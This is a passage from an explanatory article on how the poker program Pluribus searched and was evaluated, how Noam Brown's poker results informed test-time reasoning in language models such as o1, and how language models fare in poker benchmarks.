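Pluribus therefore works out a strategy for every hand it could be holding before acting with the one it has. For each player, including itself, it tracks the probability, from an outside observer's point of view, of each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The probabilities start out equal, and Pluribus updates them with Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round. If a player is equally likely to have either of two hands, and would always raise with the first but only a quarter of the time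 with the second, then after a raise the first hand has a probability of 80%.

To do this, Pluribus assumes that its opponents have followed the strategy it computed for them. This is the unsafe kind of search, which has no guarantee even with two players. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it tends to win more in practice than the safe methods. It was also about four times faster, since it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded.

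Pluribus reduces the risk by going back to the start of the current betting round every time it solves. Suppose an opponent makes an unusual bet on the flop. A search that started after the bet would need a fixed assumption about which hands the opponent bets with. Pluribus instead adds the bet to the subgame and solves the whole round again, which recalculates which hands the opponent would bet that way. It fixes only the actions it has already taken with its actual hand. Otherwise the new solution might have Pluribus playing that hand differently earlier in the round, and the strategy from the current point on could be nonsense.

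Brown and Sandholm cite evidence that unsafe search usually produces strategies with low exploitability when it starts just after new cards appear. The large two-round game in the tests for Libratus was an exception.

### The matches

For the main experiment, Brown and Sandholm recruited 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker, including all four players who had lost to Libratus. Five of them at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They knew which player was the program but saw only aliases for one another. They shared $50,000, each earning $0.40 to $1.60 a hand depending on results.

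In the other experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, a winner of six World Series of Poker events, each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies couldn't team up against the human because Pluribus has no information about its opponents' identities.

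Luck has a large effect on results over so few hands, so Brown and Sandholm used a correction called AIVAT, which uses the known probabilities of the cards and of Pluribus's own actions. Suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks half the time, and a rough estimate values betting at $300 and checking at $100, for an average of $200. If Pluribus bets and wins $500, AIVAT subtracts the $300 and adds the $200, for a score of $400. If it checks, AIVAT adds $100 to the result. These corrections cancel out on average, so the final figure is unbiased even if the estimates are poor, and good estimates remove much of the noise.

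AIVAT cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes 10,000 hands roughly as informative as 90,000 without it. It can't correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

The table shows the results. Brown and Sandholm reported one-tailed p-values, and the last column doubles them to give the two-tailed equivalents.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
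|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Elias only | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 | 0.21 |

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* noted that these win rates are lower than Libratus's 147 mbb/game, but win rates in the two games aren't directly comparable. A player who folds every hand loses 250 mbb/game at a six-player table and 750 heads-up. Each program won about a fifth of what a player in its game would lose by always folding.

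A one-tailed test checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents, not whether it was worse. That is defensible when the claim is that the program wins money, but the main result passes the usual 5% threshold only because the test was one-tailed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, so the true win rate could be close to zero or twice the reported figure. The players also finished 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the result from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

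The two experiments together are much more convincing than either alone. Combined with equal weight, they give a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. A program could beat a table of five professionals by winning mainly from the weakest of them, but Elias and Ferguson each played only against copies of Pluribus, and both lost. Ferguson's loss could easily be bad luck. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less than Elias because he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

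It is less clear how Pluribus would perform against people who had longer to study it. None of the 13 professionals played more than 9,121 hands against it, and one played only 488. Each of the four specialists had played far more hands against Libratus. Pluribus never changed its strategy, so a player who found a weakness could have kept exploiting it.

The matches also don't show how much of Pluribus's strength came from search. Brown and Sandholm did not test the parts separately, because poker's variance and the cost of paying professionals would have made that too expensive. Search probably mattered a lot, since Pluribus had a much coarser blueprint than Libratus, but there is no figure for its contribution like the one they measured for Libratus.

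Modicum used the earlier form of depth-limited search on a 4-core processor. According to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), it beat Baby Tartanian8, a former champion, by 6 mbb/game, with a standard error of 3. Libratus had beaten the same program by 63 mbb/game. Depth-limited search made this win possible with very little computing power, but at least in that version it was much weaker than Libratus, which used far more.

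The professionals found some of Pluribus's play strange. It often made "donk bets", opening the betting in a round after ending the previous one with a call, which most players consider a mistake. But its play supported the common view that just calling the big blind before the flop is a poor play for anyone but the small blind. It tried such calls early in its self-play and gradually dropped them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Elias said its main strength was mixing its actions truly at random, which people try to do and mostly can't.

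### Code and licensing

A program that beats professionals and runs on two processors would be very useful to cheats on poker sites. Brown and Sandholm published detailed pseudocode but kept the code private because they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. Withholding it also made it harder for other researchers to look for weaknesses in Pluribus.

Most of the code for Pluribus came from earlier work in Sandholm's laboratory. Two companies he founded had exclusively licensed that work: Strategic Machine, which applies it to poker, other games, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot, which applies it to defense and intelligence. Brown and Sandholm declared ownership interests in both. Facebook, where Brown was working by then, helped write the poker-specific code, which Carnegie Mellon University said would not be used for defense applications.

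### Search in later games

Pluribus used search only during play, so it still needed a decent blueprint computed without it. ReBeL (Brown and colleagues, 2020) also searches during its self-play training, and it beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/game (standard error 69) over 7,500 hands of heads-up hold'em. But it needs a probability for every hand that each player might hold, which is impractical in games with much more hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro samples a few hundred of the possible positions and searches from those, and it beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Doubling its thinking time helped less when it already had more time. With an eighth of a second per move it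 scored 56% against a version with a sixteenth, but with 16 seconds it scored 52% against a version with 8. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board game with more than 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, but the neural network was already very strong without it. In a smaller version of Stratego, the network won 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked humans without search.

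## From poker search to reasoning models, 2020 to 2026

Computing during play had improved Brown's poker programs more than any feasible increase in the size of the blueprint, and he expected something similar to help language models. In the early 2020s AI companies spent more on training these models every year, but a trained model still answered almost immediately, for less than a cent. In February 2023 Brown, then at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, told Imbue that the methods for poker and Go were fairly specific to each game. He thought a "truly general way" to use extra computation when answering could bring huge gains.

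### Where the 100,000-fold claim comes from

Brown quantified the value of thinking time in *AI Won't Plateau*, a TED talk he recorded in October 2024. In VoiceTube's transcript, he recalls that Claudico had played almost a trillion practice hands but took only about 10 milliseconds over each decision. (This simplifies a little, since Claudico did solve the river during play.) The professionals had played perhaps 10 million hands in their lives, but they stopped to think when a decision was hard. Brown said that when he tested thinking time in a program, 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In the first three years of his doctorate, he had scaled up his programs by a factor of 100.

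In his 2026 lecture slides, Brown illustrates the point with a chart for "a medium-sized poker game" and cites the 2017 paper on safe subgame solving. For that paper, Brown and Sandholm made blueprints of different sizes by sorting the hands in the last betting round into more or fewer groups. They then measured exploitability with and without search. The table gives results for two of their games in mbb/game. The results with search use the newer safe method. The finest blueprint had 30,000 groups in the two-round game and 20,000 in the three-round game.

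| Game and method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | Finest blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large two-round game, blueprint only | 284 | 165 | 41 |
| Large two-round game, with search | 49 | 39 | 10 |
| Three-round game, blueprint only | 685 | 465 | 346 |
| Three-round game, with search | 117 | 86 | 73 |

In the two-round game, search brought the smallest blueprint down to 49, and a blueprint with 150 times as many groups reached 41 without search. Search helped a bit less than a 150-fold increase in groups.

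In the three-round game, using 100 times as many groups only halved exploitability, to 346, while search cut it to 117. No blueprint in the experiment came close to 117 without search, so any estimate of the size needed is an extrapolation. If exploitability kept halving with every 100-fold increase in groups, matching search would take about 150,000 times as many. Brown's figure of 100,000 looks like an estimate of this kind, if his chart shows this game.

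That trend can't continue indefinitely, however. The three-round game has about 55 million different hands for each betting sequence in its last round. A blueprint with 276,000 times as many groups as the smallest one would give every hand its own group, and once fully solved, it would have zero exploitability. A blueprint with 20,000 groups would need only a 2,760-fold increase to reach that point, so adding search to it can't have been worth more than a 2,760-fold increase in groups. The tables also don't include thinking times, so they can't be used to explain the 20 seconds.

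The experiment supports Brown's main point, since a 100-fold larger blueprint fell far short of search in the three-round game. But the factor of 100,000 depends on the game, the starting blueprint and exploitability as the measure. In actual play, the best evidence is still the 71 mbb/game that search added to Libratus's result against Baby Tartanian8.

### Go, Hex and Diplomacy

Brown's main example from outside poker is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which he already used in the slides for his doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. The 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 also used search and was rated 3,739. Search also contributed to AlphaGo Zero's lower rating,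 because its network learned by predicting the moves that search had chosen.

The TED talk also mentions a 2021 paper in which 10 times more thinking was worth about as much as 10 times more training. This is probably Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which studied the board game Hex and found that 10 times more training could replace about 15 times more search. At that rate, going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds of search would be worth roughly a 600-fold increase in training, far less than 100,000-fold. One likely reason for the gap is that poker search also replaces a coarse abstraction with the actual hands and bets, so the first few seconds of search improve a program more than extra time would improve one that already searches.

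Cicero, which Brown helped build at Meta, played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. It predicted what the other players would do, planned its own moves, and used a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters to write messages that fitted the plan. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that, over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The result shows that planning and language can work together, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from planning.

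In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown estimated that thinking helped as much in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. That range probably summarizes his view better than the single figure from the TED talk.

### Chains of thought and majority votes

Researchers had found simpler ways to use more computation in language models well before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more problems if the prompt included examples with the working written out. This working became known as a *chain of thought*. Another method is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. This kind of majority vote raised the score of Google's mathematics model Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH,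 a set of competition problems. Brown notes that the gains level off before 100 samples.

They level off because, with more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong ones, the vote will almost always be right with enough samples. But if the right answer comes up 20% of the time and one particular mistake comes up 30% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to pick that mistake.

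Others at OpenAI had looked for a general reasoning method for language models before Brown did. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that very advanced AI was far away because nobody had such a method. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard. Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it with reinforcement learning. He told Latent Space that this work had some success and that the later results built on it.

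According to Brown, the evidence became conclusive around October or November 2023, a few months after he joined the company. Many of his colleagues had been looking for a way to learn more from limited data, not to use more computation when answering. So o1 came out of several lines of work, and the poker results were only one reason for pursuing it.

### What OpenAI reported about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Its report, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explains that the model learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. It also learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

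Accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking per question. The charts of both trends use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the one before. Because the charts omit the actual amounts, they can't be used to calculate how much training a given amount of thinking could replace, a figure Brown gave for poker.

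GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered without a long chain of thought, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring model picked from 1,000 attempts. The jump from 12% to 74%, which is most of the improvement, came from training and longer thinking together, so it doesn't measure the value of thinking time alone.

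OpenAI didn't publish the training algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward *r*, mainly for being correct. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

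Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as its accuracy improved, although the reward did not depend on length.

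### How far the comparison with poker holds

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, much as CFR compares each action with the player's current mix of actions. But OpenAI never presented o1 as running CFR, and poker AIs and reasoning models have little in common beyond the idea of spending more computation on a hard decision.

The pretrained language model plays roughly the role of the blueprint, because it supplies the knowledge that reasoning builds on. Libratus could search well only if its blueprint gave good estimates of what each hand was worth. Reasoning similarly depends on a good pretrained model, and Brown told Latent Space that it would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

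Poker search works from a complete description of the game. Libratus could list every hand its opponent might hold, and its solver returned a probability for each action it considered. A reasoning model writes a single text, in which it can drop one approach and try another, but nothing makes it consider every option, and it may miss the best one. It also learned how to reason during training, whereas people wrote Libratus's search procedure.

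The rules of poker determine exactly who wins each pot, so a solver can always compute how well one strategy does against another. During training, a reasoning model can have a similar check if the question has a known answer. When someone later asks it a new question, it has to rely on its own judgment, a vote or a scoring model. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* (2026), Brown says thinking still helps because a good solution is often easier to recognize than to find. For example, someone who stumbles on a faster way to sort a list can see immediately that it is faster. Thinking helps little with a question like a person's date of birth, which the model either knows or doesn't.

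Some critics therefore expect reasoning models to do well only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Brown responds by citing Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long reports, which no program can check in this way. He argues that people use it and can tell a good report from a mediocre one. This is reasonable evidence that the method works beyond those areas, though it is much less precise than an exam score or a win rate.

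Reasoning models have no mathematical guarantees like those of CFR and safe subgame solving. A chain of thought can get longer and still end in a wrong answer. Pluribus had already succeeded without most of these guarantees, so their absence doesn't show that reasoning models will fail, but the case for these models has to rest on test results.

### Why self-play doesn't carry over

AlphaGo learned first from human games, then added search, and finally improved through self-play. Language models seem to have taken the equivalent of the first two steps, but Brown thinks making them superhuman through self-play will be much harder. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can lead to an equilibrium, which is a sensible goal. Outside such games, it is often unclear what the two copies of a model should be trying to win.

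In mathematics, for example, one copy of a model could set problems for another to solve. The first copy could win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard for a language model to compute but teach it nothing interesting.

Brown ran into a related problem in Diplomacy. He began by looking for an equilibrium, as in poker, but found that a player who needs allies has to adapt to the other players. He compared not adapting with insisting on speaking English in a group of French speakers.

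### Thinking for weeks

Brown says o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. In 2026, software that calls a model repeatedly and keeps track of the work can run for days or weeks. Models also get more out of the same amount of thinking. Brown told Latent Space that o3 was far better than the o1 preview without thinking radically longer.

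A chain of thought is serial, since each step depends on the ones before it, and at some point the wait becomes the main obstacle. Researchers testing a model that thinks for three weeks must wait three weeks for the result before planning the next experiment. Brown called this the strongest argument for expecting slow progress. Running many attempts at once takes less time but uses computing power less efficiently, as majority voting shows. This is one reason he is interested in having several agents work together.

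If performance depends so much on thinking time, a single benchmark score is weak evidence of what a model can do. Brown wants developers to plot scores against the compute, time or money spent. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, he applied the same argument to the tests companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. His slides put the typical cost of such tests at under $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million getting a model to help with a weapon. He suggests measuring how performance rises with spending and extrapolating to larger budgets.

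The first half of this proposal is clearly right, because a test with a small budget can't rule out what a large one would achieve. Projection is riskier because, as with the 100,000-fold claim, a trend may not hold beyond the measured range. The trend for majority voting, for example, stops early. Brown acknowledges a version of this problem for agents that work for months, since the only way to be sure what one will do after a month is to run it for a month. He also sees a benefit in expensive tests, which give some warning of what is coming because a result that costs $1 million today might cost $100 a year later.

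Better pretraining may also reduce how much reasoning a model needs to write out before it answers. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that GPT-4.5 sometimes made mistakes at tic-tac-toe when it answered without reasoning. He said a much larger model might play perfectly without it, much as the Stratego network played very well without search.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose models can now play poker. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament among nine chatbots, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, though the models had trouble with bluffing and basic math. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced another tournament, for heads-up no-limit hold'em. These tournaments rank the models only against one another.

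*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each model over 5,000 heads-up hands against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that searches during play. The researchers work for the company that makes the program. The models had no tools, and AIVAT reduced the effect of luck. The table converts some results to mbb/game and gives the time per hand, which is each model's total running time divided by the number of hands.

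| Player | Result (mbb/game) | Average time per hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 ± 39 | 1.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | 40 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o | −649 ± 150 | 5 seconds |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 | |
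| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | 9 seconds |

Every model lost, but models have improved greatly since GPT-4 (2023). These results are from March 2026, several model generations ago, so the best current models may well do better.

GPT-5.3 took three and a half times as long on the extra high thinking setting as on the high setting, but the difference in results was well within the margin of error. Pluribus, by comparison, averaged 20 seconds a hand on two processors.

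The best models were perhaps closer to older poker programs than this suggests. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/game, slightly more than GPT-5.3 lost. That doesn't show that GPT-5.3 could match Slumbot in direct play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms, and that their actions sometimes contradicted their reasoning.

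GPT-5.3 made some very basic mistakes, such as misreading about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. A deeper problem is that the models seemed to base their decisions only on the cards they actually held. When GPT-5.3 reraised before the flop, it nearly always had one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI did not exploit this because it does not adapt to its opponents, and Provost and colleagues expect that an opponent who did adapt could win considerably more.
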